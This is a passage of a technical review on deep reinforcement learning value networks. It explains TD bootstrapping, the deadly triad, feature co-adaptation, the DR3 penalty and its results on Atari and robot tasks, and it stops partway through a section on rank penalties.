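# Feature normalisation and feature co-adaptation in deep reinforcement learning

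## How value networks learn and what is measured inside them

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward, and a neural network stores what it has learned. The network's features are the numbers that its last hidden layer computes for an input, which a final step turns into a prediction. Feature co-adaptation is a drift during training in which the features of successive situations grow larger, more alike or both. Feature normalisation is any layer that fixes or bounds the scale of such numbers. Researchers came to study the two together because these networks learn from targets that they partly produce themselves, and this kind of training fails in ways that ordinary training seldom does.

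### States, actions and values

At each time step the program, or agent, observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r (a single number) and moves to the next state s′. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the last four frames of a video game as the state and gave the agent between 4 and 18 actions to choose from, depending on the game. The reward was the change in score, which they clipped to +1, 0 or −1 so that they could use the same learning rate for every game.

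The agent tries to maximise its return, the discounted sum of rewards r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. If no reward exceeds 1, discounting keeps the return from exceeding 1/(1−γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99, so a network that predicts 5,000 must be wrong. Value divergence means that the predictions grow far beyond any return the task can give.

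A value network, or critic, is a neural network that predicts Q(s,a), the discounted sum of rewards that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. If it has accurate values for the best possible policy, the agent can act well by taking the highest-valued action in every state.

Nobody hands the network the correct values, though, and waiting for the end of every game to add up the rewards is slow and noisy. Q-learning uses a shortcut. The value of acting now should equal the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, and the network already has an estimate of the latter. Training therefore minimises the squared temporal-difference (TD) loss:

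L = ( r + γ Q̄(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) )²

The expression r + γQ̄(s′,a′) is the target, and the difference inside the brackets is the TD error. In Q-learning, a′ is the action with the highest predicted value in s′. In methods that train a separate policy network, a′ comes from that policy. Training on a target that contains the network's own prediction is called bootstrapping. Mnih and colleagues pointed out that this differs from supervised learning, where the labels are fixed before training begins.

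The bar in Q̄ marks the target network, a delayed copy of the value network that keeps the targets more stable. Some methods copy the value network's weights to the target network at intervals, and others set the target weights to a moving average of the value network's weights.

### One update, in numbers

It helps to cut the network in two, as Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *DR3*, did. Everything up to the last hidden layer turns a state and an action into a feature vector φ(s,a). A final linear layer with weights w then computes the value:

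Q(s,a) = w·φ(s,a)

The dot means: multiply each feature by its weight and add up the products.

In a toy example, a network has two features and weights w = (1, 1), and the discount is γ = 0.9. The current pair has features φ = (1, 2), so its predicted value is 3. The next pair has features φ′ = (2, 2), so its predicted value is 4. The agent receives a reward of 1, so the target is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, and the prediction is 1.6 too low.

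Each gradient descent step on the output layer changes w by the step size times the TD error times φ. With a step size of 0.1 (which absorbs the factor of 2 from the square), the change is 0.1 × 1.6 × (1, 2) = (0.16, 0.32). The new weights are (1.16, 1.32), and the prediction for the current pair rises from 3 to 3.8. With a target network, the target is still 4.6, so the step halves the error from 1.6 to 0.8.

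But the next pair uses the same weights, so its value has also risen, from 4 to 4.96, although nothing new happened there. Without a target network, the target is now 1 + 0.9 × 4.96 = 5.464. The shortfall is 1.664, slightly more than before the update, because the target rose by more than the value being trained toward it.

An update at one state-action pair changes the value of any other pair by the step size, times the TD error, times the dot product of the two feature vectors. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, derived this rule exactly for a linear layer on fixed features. In a full network the earlier layers learn too, so an update also changes φ for every input that passes through the same weights. The rule still holds to a first approximation if the dot product of the two predictions' gradients replaces that of the feature vectors.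 This coupling is not a defect in itself, because an agent rarely meets exactly the same screen twice, and a network is useful only because what it learns about one state carries over to others.

### The deadly triad

In the toy example, the TD error grows by 4% each time the same update is repeated, and after a hundred repetitions it is about fifty times its original size. This growth requires three ingredients. Function approximation, here the shared weights, lets an update at one pair raise the value of the next. Bootstrapping feeds that rise back into the target. Off-policy data, whose distribution does not match the policy being evaluated, lets training revisit the first pair repeatedly without ever correcting the second. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, named this combination the deadly triad. Removing any one of the three can break the loop.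 A table with a separate entry for each pair has no shared weights, and a target made of actual returns does not move when the value estimates change. With on-policy data and linear features, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, simple TD learning provably converges. Adding a target network is less effective. If the toy network trains until it matches the frozen target of 4.6 and only then copies its weights to the target network, a shortfall of 1.73 reappears. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) also shows, with a classic two-state example, that a target network slows the divergence but does not stop it.

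Van Hasselt's group tested how often this happens in real networks by training 336 variants of a Q-learning agent on 57 Atari games, three times each. No run's estimates grew without limit, but many passed the ceiling of 100, including 61% of the runs that used plain Q-learning with no target network. The estimates frequently climbed past a million before they came back down. Runs with unrealistic values tended to play worse. The triad is therefore a real hazard for deep networks, but it remains to explain why some networks escape it.

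### Online and offline training

In online training, the agent keeps acting while it learns, and its new experience joins the data. In offline training, it has only a fixed dataset that some other policy collected. The difference matters because an online agent can correct a mistaken value for an untried action by trying it. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) explains that, in offline training, the target uses the value of an action that the dataset may not contain, the policy leans toward actions whose values are too high, and the agent cannot correct these errors by trying the actions.

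Three algorithms recur in the experiments:

- DQN (deep Q-network), which Mnih and colleagues introduced, applies the TD loss to random samples from a memory of past play and acts by taking the highest-valued action, apart from occasional random moves.
- Soft actor-critic, which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) describe in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, trains a critic alongside a policy network (the actor) for continuous actions such as robot movements, and pays the actor a bonus for keeping its behaviour random.
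- CQL (conservative Q-learning) adds to the TD loss a term that pushes down the values of actions absent from the dataset and pushes up those of actions in it.

### Measurements

The length of a feature vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The toy vectors (1, 2) and (2, 2) have lengths 2.24 and 2.83. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, here 6 / (2.24 × 2.83) = 0.95. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A dot product can therefore grow because the vectors get longer or because they turn toward each other, and these two causes may need different remedies.

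Effective rank counts how many independent directions a set of feature vectors really uses. Stack the vectors of a batch into a matrix and compute its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how strongly the batch extends along each direction. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define effective rank as the smallest k for which

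(σ₁ + … + σₖ) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 0.99

where d is the number of features. With singular values 60, 39.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first two make up 99.5% of the total, so the effective rank is 2 although there are four features. In their offline Atari runs, networks with 512 features often ended up with an effective rank between 20 and 100.

The dormant fraction is the share of individual units whose activation is low relative to the rest of their layer. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) score each unit by dividing its average absolute activation by the layer's mean, and call the unit dormant if the score is at or below a threshold τ. Suppose a layer has four units with average absolute activations of 2, 1.5, 0.45 and 0.05. The layer mean is 1, so at τ = 0.1 only the last unit is dormant and the dormant fraction is 25%. The choice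 of τ matters when comparing results, because the group used 0 in its first analyses and 0.1 in most of its later ones.

The update-to-data (UTD) ratio, also called the replay ratio, is the number of gradient updates per environment step. DQN makes one update every four steps, a ratio of 0.25, and soft actor-critic makes one per step. A higher ratio gets more learning from each interaction, which is useful when training on a real robot, but it also repeats the bootstrapping loop more often on the same data. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, raised soft actor-critic's ratio to 20 and got poor results on Ant and Humanoid, the hardest of their four simulated tasks. Their own method, which trained ten critics in parallel, avoided this problem at the same ratio.

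Atari scores come in wildly different units, so researchers rescale them. The human-normalised score, in the form that Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) gave in *From Pixels to Actions*, is

100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

where "random" is the score of random play and "human" that of a human tester. If random play earns 200 points and the human 5,200, an agent with 2,700 has a score of 50%. This still leaves extremes. The best overall configuration in van Hasselt's study scored 5,719% on Atlantis and 0% on Montezuma's Revenge, and Atlantis alone added about 100 points to the mean over 57 games.

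In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) proposed the interquartile mean as a replacement. It is the average of the runs that remain after discarding the lowest and highest quarter. For scores of 0, 10, 20, 40, 60, 120, 150 and 5,700, the ordinary mean is 762.5 and the interquartile mean is 60. The median also resists outliers, but it ignores most of the data. On a 26-game benchmark, they found that a reliable median requires about 50 to 100 runs per game, while researchers usually do 3 to 10. Small differences between methods may therefore be due to chance, whichever average a paper reports.

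### Why value networks stayed small

In language and vision, a larger model trained on enough data is usually better, but for a long time this was not true of value networks. The 2013 DQN had two convolutional layers (layers that scan an image for local patterns) and one hidden layer of 256 units, and in 2021 Chen's group still used critics with two hidden layers of 256 units. According to *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales and Generalizes* (2022), such small designs remained in use for a decade because added capacity tended to make training unstable or scores worse. The problem remains for anyone who simply enlarges a standard network. In *TQL* (2026), Dong, Hung and colleagues scaled up a critic built on the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, and in one case its success rate fell from 46% to 6%.

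Yet larger critics can work. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) cites several studies in which properly scaled networks brought very large gains in online training. Dong and colleagues list the methods people have used to achieve this: periodic weight resets, normalisation, new architectures, and classification losses in place of the squared TD error. Successful systems tend to combine these methods, which makes it hard to tell what normalisation contributes. The 2022 offline Q-learning system, for example, adopted a larger architecture, a classification loss and feature normalisation together.

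## How bootstrapping makes the features of successive states alike

The dot product between the feature vectors of a state-action pair and its successor matters more than any other, because an update to the pair's value changes its own target through this dot product. In *DR3*, Kumar and colleagues found that it tends to keep growing during training, although the TD loss contains no term for it. They named this growth feature co-adaptation and proposed a mathematical explanation, which is harder to defend than the observation itself.

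### Four ways to train on the same data

The group chose two Atari games and, for each, took a random 1% of the transitions that a DQN agent had stored while learning to play. On this fixed data they trained value networks with four kinds of target:

- Supervised regression used the return that actually followed in the recorded game, without any bootstrapping.
- Offline SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action) bootstrapped from the action that the recorded agent really took next, so the next pair (s′,a′) was itself in the dataset.
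- TD-learning bootstrapped from an average of the predicted values over the actions that the recorded agent might have taken in s′.
- Q-learning bootstrapped from the action with the highest predicted value in s′.

Supervised regression, offline SARSA and TD-learning behaved differently, although all three estimate the value of the policy that collected the data. The average dot product of successive features levelled off at a small value under supervised regression and did much the same under offline SARSA, but it kept rising under TD-learning and Q-learning. The average predicted value was a poor indicator of this rise, because it settled at a stable level while the dot products climbed. Q-learning's average prediction stayed fairly steady even when its dot products had become extremely large, though TD-learning eventually became unstable and produced wrong values.

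Bootstrapping alone cannot explain the rise, since offline SARSA bootstraps too. TD-learning differs in that it samples the next action from the policy that collected the data. It therefore avoids actions that this policy would never take (out-of-distribution actions), which are a common problem in offline training. But many of the policy's ordinary actions are missing from a small dataset by chance (out-of-sample actions). Training then uses the values of these state-action pairs as targets without ever training those values themselves.

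The same difference appeared in two small maze tasks, where the group knew the data-collecting policy exactly and trained on only 256 transitions. The dot products under TD-learning and offline SARSA rose together for the first few updates. Then those under TD-learning grew larger than those under SARSA, which levelled off or fell. On five Atari games, the dot products rose under both DQN and CQL, so CQL's penalty on the values of unseen actions does not prevent co-adaptation. DQN's values diverged on one of the five games, Seaquest, where the dot products had already been rising.

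Updating the target network less often does not reliably lower the dot products either. In another maze, copying the weights every 10 updates instead of every 5 lowered them, but intervals in the hundreds raised them again. Kumar and colleagues did not explain why.

Much of what is called co-adaptation is growth in the length of the feature vectors. On the Atari games, the cosine similarity between the features of successive states was close to 1 and did not indicate whether performance was degrading. When vectors already point the same way, their dot product can increase only if they get longer. On two simulated robots, Ant and Walker2d, the cosine similarity rose to nearly 1 and stayed there. On a third, Hopper, it fell during training while the dot products rose.

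### Noise and the choice among perfect fits

The proposed explanation starts from supervised learning. An overparameterised network has far more weights than training examples, so many different settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. The loss is zero at all of these settings, so noise in the training process can determine which one the network reaches.

The smallest example is a "network" with two weights, u and v, whose prediction is their product uv and whose target is 1. The settings (1, 1) and (4, ¼) both fit exactly. Suppose now that the label carries fresh random noise at every step, so that the error e is never quite zero. A gradient step on half the squared error changes u to u − ηev and v to v − ηeu, where η is the step size. Squaring both and subtracting gives

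new (u² − v²) = (1 − η²e²) × old (u² − v²)

The gap between u² and v² shrinks at every step, whatever the sign of the error. Training moves along the curve of perfect fits from (4, ¼) toward (1, 1), although the noise-free loss is zero at both points. The two points differ in the squared length of the prediction's gradient, u² + v², which is about 16 at the first and 2 at the second.

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) worked out the general version in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*. With noisy labels, stochastic gradient descent drifts among the perfect fits toward those with a small sum of squared gradient norms over the training examples. That sum is called an implicit regulariser because training reduces it even though it is not in the loss. The drift is slow because its speed depends on the square of the step size, as in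 the two-weight example. In the group's experiment on recovering a matrix from measurements, the benefit appeared on that longer timescale. The test error went to zero with label noise and stayed high without it.

In supervised learning this is a welcome effect, since a network with small gradients changes its predictions less when its weights shift a little.

### What bootstrapping adds

The same calculation for TD learning has one more term. When noise displaces the weights by a small random vector ν, the prediction for a single transition whose TD error was zero no longer matches its target. To first order, the gap is ν·(∇Q − γ∇Q′), where ∇Q and ∇Q′ are the gradients of the predicted values at the current and next state-action pairs. The gradient that multiplies this gap in the update also changes, from ∇Q to ∇Q + Hν, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of Q(s,a).

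Each of these two changes averages out to zero over many random displacements, but their product does not, because the same ν appears in both. If the displacements have variance σ² in every direction, the average update is

−ησ² H(∇Q − γ∇Q′)

Without bootstrapping only the part with −H∇Q remains. It is the direction in which the squared length of ∇Q falls fastest, so this is the supervised regulariser again. The new part, +γH∇Q′, is the direction in which the dot product ∇Q·∇Q′ rises fastest if ∇Q′ stays fixed. (There is one other term of the same order. It points along ∇Q, where the TD loss itself pulls the weights back, and the full proof bounds it.)

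Kumar and colleagues combine the two parts into a single regulariser for TD learning:

R = Σ ( ‖∇Q‖² − γ ∇Q·[∇Q′] )

The factor in square brackets counts as a constant. Strictly, the calculation above puts a factor of ½ on the first term, which changes the terms' relative size but not their signs. For the output layer, the gradient of w·φ with respect to w is φ, so the second term is −γ φ(s,a)·φ(s′,a′). A network can therefore lower R by increasing the dot product of successive features.

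This also explains why it matters whether the next pair is in the dataset. Suppose pairs A and B lead to each other, and training updates both. If their gradients have length 1 and point the same way, and γ = 0.9, then R is 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2. Making both gradients ten times longer raises R to 20, so the drift is toward shorter gradients. More generally, if the next pairs are the same pairs in a different order, the sum of the dot products cannot exceed the sum of the squared lengths. R is then at least (1 − γ) times the sum of the squared lengths, and the way to reduce it is to shrink the gradients, much as in supervised learning.

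Suppose A leads to a pair C from which no recorded transition starts. R then includes the squared length of A's gradient but not of C's. If A's gradient has length 1 and C's has length 10 in the same direction, R is 1 − 9 = −8. If C's has length 100, R is −89, and R has no lower bound as C's gradient grows. The brackets mean that the drift acts only on A's gradient. C's gradient also changes, because the same weights produce both, but the theorem does not show that it must grow.

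The theorem describes training near a point where the TD error of every transition in the data is zero. It assumes that the network has many more weights than there are transitions, that the step size is small, and that the next action is a fixed function of the next state. It also assumes that the targets come from the current network rather than a delayed copy. The noise must be Gaussian, independent from step to step, and confined to the same directions of weight space as the TD updates, with the main axes of the two roughly aligned. Without this alignment, noisy TD learning may not settle at the zero-error point.

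The noise model is the weakest part. Nobody knows the true covariance of the noise in a real training run, and the simple formula for R assumes that the accumulated displacements are equally large in every direction, which Kumar and colleagues say is a modelling choice. If every TD error is zero, every mini-batch also produces an update of zero, so something other than random sampling of the data, the usual source of noise in gradient descent, has to keep disturbing the targets.

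### When linear TD cannot converge

Why would large dot products do any harm? The *DR3* argument freezes the features and trains only the output weights w. Each step over the whole dataset is then

w ← w + η Σ φ (r + γ w·φ′ − w·φ)

and it multiplies the distance from the solution by I − ηA, where A = Σ φ(φ − γφ′)ᵀ. This distance can shrink in every direction only if all eigenvalues of A have a positive real part. The proposition is that linear TD fails to converge whenever

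Σ φ·φ′ ≥ (1/γ) Σ ‖φ‖²

The proof uses the trace of A, which is Σ‖φ‖² − γ Σ φ·φ′ and is zero or negative under this condition. The trace is also the sum of the real parts of the eigenvalues, so at least one eigenvalue has a real part that is zero or negative, and the error in the corresponding direction does not shrink at any step size.

A single transition can make the weight diverge. Suppose the reward is zero, the current feature is 1, the next feature is 2 and γ = 0.9. The current value is w, the target is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, and the TD error is 0.8w, so each step multiplies the weight by 1 + 0.8η. With η = 0.1, the weight grows 8% per step, and a weight that starts at 1 passes 2,000 within a hundred steps, although a weight of 0 would fit the data exactly. The two-feature network in the earlier numerical example also meets the condition for divergence, because its dot product, 6, exceeds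 its squared length divided by γ, 5.56.

The large value at the second state is harmful only when no update corrects it. If the dataset also contains a transition that starts at the second state and ends the episode with zero reward, that transition's update subtracts 4ηw from the weight. Each full step then multiplies the weight by 1 − 3.2η, so for small steps the weight shrinks to zero.

For a single transition to meet the condition, the next feature vector must be longer than the current one, by at least 11% at γ = 0.9 and 1% at γ = 0.99, even if both point in the same direction. This is because two vectors of equal length have a dot product of at most their squared length, which is below the threshold for any γ under 1. The condition also cannot hold if the next state-action pairs are the current pairs reordered, which is the idealised form of offline SARSA. It is sufficient for divergence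 but not necessary, because the trace can be positive while one eigenvalue is negative.

Likeness in direction has a different cost, which *Adaptive Regularization of Representation Rank as an Implicit Constraint of Bellman Equation* (2024) brings out. If the values are correct, the reward must equal w·(φ − γφ′), where φ′ now stands for the average feature vector of the next pair. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, and squaring and rearranging gives

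φ·φ′ ≤ ( ‖φ‖² + γ²‖φ′‖² − r²/‖w‖² ) / 2γ

If the features and output weights all have length 1, γ is 0.9 and the reward is 0.5, the features of successive states can have a cosine similarity of at most 0.87. Above that, no output weights of length 1 can represent the reward between the two states. But when the reward is zero, the bound is 1.006, which has no effect because cosine similarity cannot exceed 1. Most steps in an Atari game bring no reward, which may be part of the reason why Kumar and colleagues could learn so little from cosine similarities near 1.

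### Starting from a good network

If the theory is right, a network that plays well and has small feature dot products is not a stable point for noisy TD learning, so further training should move it away from that state. Kumar and colleagues tested this by starting DQN and CQL from such a checkpoint and continuing to train on the fixed data. Performance fell immediately and the dot products rose. On Asterix, CQL's score dropped from about 5,000 to about 2,000 within 100 iterations, with a similar decline on Breakout.

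The training loss stayed small throughout for both algorithms, so a failure to minimise the TD error does not explain the rising dot products. CQL also declined, which is evidence against the usual suspicion that overvalued, untried actions caused all the damage.

The test shows that good solutions do not last under continued offline training. Dot products rose as scores fell, but either could have caused the other, or both could have had another cause, such as the gradual corruption of values at unseen state-action pairs. Adding a penalty on the dot products kept the Asterix score at about 4,300. This is better evidence that rising dot products lower scores, because the experimenters changed the dot products directly. But the penalty also shortens the feature vectors, which alone can alter training in several ways.

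### Cause and correlation

The strongest causal evidence comes from comparing TD-learning with offline SARSA, which estimate the value of the same policy from the same data and differ only in the source of the next action. The comparison shows that unseen next actions increase the dot products, at least in two Atari games and two mazes. None of these comparisons varied the noise, so they provide little evidence about whether the implicit regulariser is responsible. A simpler explanation predicts the same contrast. Training never corrects the value of a state-action pair that appears only in targets, so errors there persist and feed back.

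The mathematics also lacks a theorem connecting the regulariser to the non-convergence proposition. The regulariser might explain how co-adapted features arise in a deep network, but it exists only when features can change. In a linear model H is zero, the drift vanishes and R is a constant. The non-convergence proposition describes what co-adapted features would do in a linear model, and it holds only when features stay fixed.

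A rising dot product is a symptom worth watching, but its size alone does not show whether a network is about to diverge. Doubling every feature and halving the output weights quadruples the dot products but leaves all predictions unchanged. The threshold in the proposition is a ratio, which this rescaling does not affect, whereas the curves that Kumar and colleagues plotted show the dot product by itself. If current and next features grow at the same rate, the ratio stays near 1 and below the threshold, which would explain how Q-learning could combine enormous dot products with a flat average value.

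### A condition for deep networks

Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, carried the stability argument over to networks whose features change. They replaced the dot product of last-layer features with that of the full gradients, known as the neural tangent kernel, which Achiam and colleagues had already used to analyse deep Q-learning. For a single pair x with successor x*, and k for the kernel, the TD error grows if

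γ k(x*, x) > k(x, x)

Yue and colleagues call this loop self-excitation. It is the same loop as in the earlier two-feature example, where the target grew faster than the prediction. For a whole dataset, the test is whether the matrix γG(X*, X) − G(X, X) has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, where each G collects the kernel values between two sets of pairs. The trace makes the same comparison for linear features, but it gives only a sufficient condition, while this test is exact. The test requires the preferred actions and the direction of the kernel to have settled. Yue and colleagues saw both settle in all their environments but could not explain why.

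Their predictions were unusually precise. When they varied the discount factor, predicted values eventually passed a million in the runs with a positive largest eigenvalue and not in the others. In a two-layer network under plain gradient descent, the theory implies that the inverse of the error falls linearly to zero. They fitted a line to steps 450 to 500 and predicted a breakdown at step 605, which is when it happened. These experiments used no delayed target network and no constraint on the policy, so they show the loop in a purer form than most working systems would.

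The self-excitation account needs neither noise nor a perfect fit, and Yue and colleagues criticise *DR3* for relying on both. In practice, they note, the critic's loss is mostly not close to zero, so the theorem does not cover real training runs. They also tried the *DR3* penalty on Diff-QL, an offline method with a diffusion model as its policy, and found no substantive gain in stability or performance after a thorough search over penalty strengths. This result is evidence against the idea that large feature dot products are the common cause of trouble in offline training, though one failure on one algorithm does not cancel the improvements elsewhere. Self-excitation is so far the better-tested explanation of outright divergence, but it explains less about the runs in which values stay flat and play still gets worse.

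### Can noise and bootstrapping also help?

In the *DR3* theory, noise drives the network toward co-adapted features. *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (Settai, Kozuno and Ito, 2026) proves that noise can also stabilise learning. The proof concerns a two-layer network in the limit of very many neurons, with random noise on every weight and a penalty on large weights. If the target were fixed, the noise and penalty together would bring the network to a unique solution at a certain rate. In practice, the target changes with the network. If that rate exceeds the target's sensitivity to changes in the network, the network still converges exponentially fast to a single solution. An extension covers a form of off-policy Q-learning. However, the learned values are biased, and the bound on this bias grows with the noise level.

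The two results do not contradict each other, because their settings hardly overlap. Settai and colleagues add noise in all directions of weight space, while the noise in *DR3* is confined to the directions that the data determine. They also assume that each neuron's contribution to the value is bounded, so predictions cannot diverge and the theorem is only about whether they settle down. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that noise is generally harmful.

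The design of the network also affects the features. Agrawalla, Nauman and Kumar (2026), in *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?*, examined critics that start from a random number and refine it into a value over several small steps, with a training signal at each step. On ordinary TD targets, these critics learned features that spread more evenly over the available directions than those of standard critics. The researchers attribute this to the refinement steps absorbing part of every shift in the targets, so that the features have to change less.

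In *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (November 2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues give the most favourable theoretical account of bootstrapping. They construct a family of tasks with a fixed number of stages, in which rewards and transitions depend on hidden quadratic functions of a d-dimensional observation. The critic is a two-layer network that receives only the raw observation. They prove that a single TD update is enough to shift the hidden features toward the quadratic signal, provided the update's target carries enough of that signal. They also compare a full update with one that changes only the output layer, using the same data and targets. With enough data and neurons, the full update predicts better, and its response to the quadratic signal is 2(d + 1) times as large, or 22 times for ten-dimensional observations.

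More surprisingly, even a stage with no reward can learn which next states are promising. Suppose the next stage's critic has learned, roughly, that one action is worth c + βg and the other c − βg, where g is a hidden quadratic function of the next state. The better action is then worth c + β|g|, which is correlated with g in these tasks, so the earlier stage has a useful target even when β is still far from its correct value. As training goes on, the later critics improve, and so do the targets they provide. The prediction error falls exponentially with the number of updates, up to an offset shared by both actions and errors from limited data and width.

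So bootstrapped targets can build useful features even when they are inaccurate. But the construction leaves out the conditions under which Kumar and colleagues found co-adaptation. Each stage has its own weights, so an update cannot raise its own target, as it does in a shared network. The data are fresh for each update and come from uniformly random play, so no action stays untried for long. A standard offline critic uses one set of weights for all states and learns from a fixed dataset. Its targets carry information about distant rewards, but they also carry errors from state-action pairs that are not in the dataset.

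## Penalties that push features apart

If rising dot products between successive features damage a value network, the most direct remedy is to make them part of the loss. In *DR3*, Kumar and colleagues kept the loss of an existing offline algorithm and added the penalty

c Σ φ(s,a)·φ(s′,a′)

where the sum runs over recorded transitions and the coefficient c sets the penalty's strength. Nothing else in the algorithm changes.

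### From theory to a usable penalty

The group designed the penalty to cancel the term in their implicit regulariser that favours large dot products. The exact term involves the gradients of the whole network and a matrix describing how noise accumulates in each direction of weight space. They replaced this matrix with the identity matrix, the same simplification that gave the short formula for R. They also kept only the last layer's gradients, which are the feature vectors, because dot products of full gradients are slow to compute for every example.

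The choice of matrix was checked on five Atari games by using the matrix that label noise would produce. This required 20 extra rounds of calculation at every gradient step, and a run took about eight days. On four of the five games, the learning curves were almost identical to those of the simple penalty.

The practical penalty also departs from the theory by changing the features of both pairs, because this gave slightly better scores. The implicit regulariser treats the next pair's features as a constant. Good results with DR3 are therefore only weak evidence for the noise theory, since they would also be expected if large dot products were harmful for any other reason.

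### Atari results

Kumar and colleagues tested the DR3 penalty on 17 Atari games, with five runs per game. They used three datasets. Two were random samples of 1% and 5% of the experience a DQN agent stored while learning, and the third was the first 10% of that experience, which contains weaker play. They added DR3 to CQL and to REM (random ensemble mixture), which trains 200 value estimates on shared features and uses random weighted averages of them as targets.

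An offline agent cannot try out its policy to find the best moment to stop training. The group therefore reported the average score over the whole of training as well as the final score. The figures are interquartile means of normalised scores:

| Algorithm and data | Average, without DR3 | Average, with DR3 | Final, without DR3 | Final, with DR3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL, 1% | 43.7 | 56.9 | 44.4 | 61.6 |
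| CQL, 5% | 78.1 | 105.7 | 89.6 | 100.2 |
| CQL, first 10% | 59.3 | 65.8 | 57.4 | 67.0 |
| REM, 1% | 4.0 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 13.1 |
| REM, 5% | 25.9 | 60.2 | 3.9 | 74.8 |
| REM, first 10% | 53.3 | 73.8 | 24.9 | 72.4 |

The averages rose in every row, and the 95% confidence intervals are too narrow to account for the gains. The effect on CQL's final scores is less certain, because the intervals with and without DR3 overlap on two of the three datasets. DR3 had a larger effect on REM. On the 5% data, REM without DR3 improved at first and then lost nearly all of its gains, while REM with DR3 finished above its own average. Holding the next features constant, as in the theory, gave REM an average of 55.5 on the same data instead of 60.2.

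The penalty slows this unlearning but does not stop it. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that performance with DR3 still falls from its peak. On Seaquest with 5% of the data, for example, CQL with DR3 averaged 3,722 points over training but finished at 2,031.

The gains also varied widely between games. With 1% of the data, DR3 lowered CQL's final score on 7 of the 17 games. On Demon Attack, the score fell from 1,970 to 386, although DR3 doubled the score on that game with 5% of the data. On Beam Rider, DR3 made CQL worse on all three datasets.

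### Mazes, drawers and simulated robots

In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot must navigate a maze. The group trained CQL for up to 3 million steps at three times the usual learning rate, long enough for unlearning to appear. On the medium-play task, CQL finished with a mean score of 16 and CQL with DR3 with 71, each over only three runs. CQL's standard deviation was 27, which scores of 47, 1 and 0 would produce, so one run may have partly learned the task while the other two failed. On the two large-maze tasks, CQL finished at about 0, and DR3 raised this to 26 and 28. On the easiest task, CQL scored 87 without DR3 and 90 with it. Across all six tasks at 2 million steps, a run with DR3 had an estimated 83% chance of beating a run without it (95% interval 70% to 96%). DR3 also raised scores by 9 to 20 points on three kitchen tasks for a robot arm, again with three runs each.

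In the two image-based tasks, a robot arm had to take an object out of a closed drawer after clearing away whatever blocked it. The reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The base algorithm was COG, which applies CQL to a small set of task recordings and a larger set of recordings of other behaviour. The group used only 5% or 25% of the original data to make the tasks harder. COG with DR3 learned faster and reached higher final performance than COG alone on both tasks, but the group published these results only as learning curves.

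On the simulated robots Ant and Walker2d, CQL's performance collapsed within 1 to 1.5 million steps, while CQL with DR3 remained stable for 4 million. Varying the strength of CQL's own penalty, which controls how cautious it is, from 1 to 20 did not prevent the collapse.

DR3 had mixed results with BRAC, an algorithm that keeps the policy close to the one that collected the data. Kumar and colleagues report a gain of 13.8 points in median performance over 15 datasets, which is the difference between the median scores with and without DR3. DR3 raised the final score on 8 datasets and lowered it on 7, and the median change was only 2.9 points. One score rose from 2 to 72 and another fell from 25 to 7. Yue and colleagues got no substantive gain on Diff-QL, which also suggests that the benefit depends on the base algorithm.

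### Tuning, and the problem of shrinking features

The right value of c varies widely. On Atari, the group tried four values on five of the 17 games and kept the best, which was 0.001 for REM and 0.03 for CQL. For AntMaze and the kitchen tasks, they used the smallest c at which the predicted values did not diverge, which was 0.001 for AntMaze and 1.0 for the kitchen. Checking for divergence is more practical because it needs only the network's predictions, while the Atari method needs test games that a purely offline agent cannot play.

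A deeper difficulty is that a dot product falls when vectors get shorter as well as when they turn apart. Take the earlier toy features, φ = (1, 2) and φ′ = (2, 2), whose dot product is 6. The gradient of the dot product with respect to φ is φ′, and the gradient with respect to φ′ is φ. If the step size times c is 0.1, one step on the penalty alone gives (0.8, 1.8) and (1.9, 1.8), with a dot product of 4.76. Most of this reduction comes from shrinkage, since the product of the two lengths falls by 18% while the cosine similarity falls only from 0.95 to 0.92. If the vectors point in exactly the same direction, the step does not turn them at all, and on Atari the cosine similarities were close to 1 to begin with.

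Shrinking the features can lower the penalty without changing any predictions, because larger output weights can compensate. In practice, DR3 generally also lowered the cosine similarity, although it occasionally raised it. Kumar and colleagues did not compare DR3 with a penalty on feature length alone, so it is unclear from their tests how much of the benefit came from separating the features. L2 normalisation prevents shrinkage by fixing the length of every feature vector.

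### Penalties on rank and on values

A year before *DR3*, Kumar and colleagues had tried to prevent the loss of effective rank with a penalty of its own. Effective rank is a count, so gradient descent cannot act on it directly. They used the singular values of a batch of features instead and added

0.001 × (σ₁² − σ_d²)

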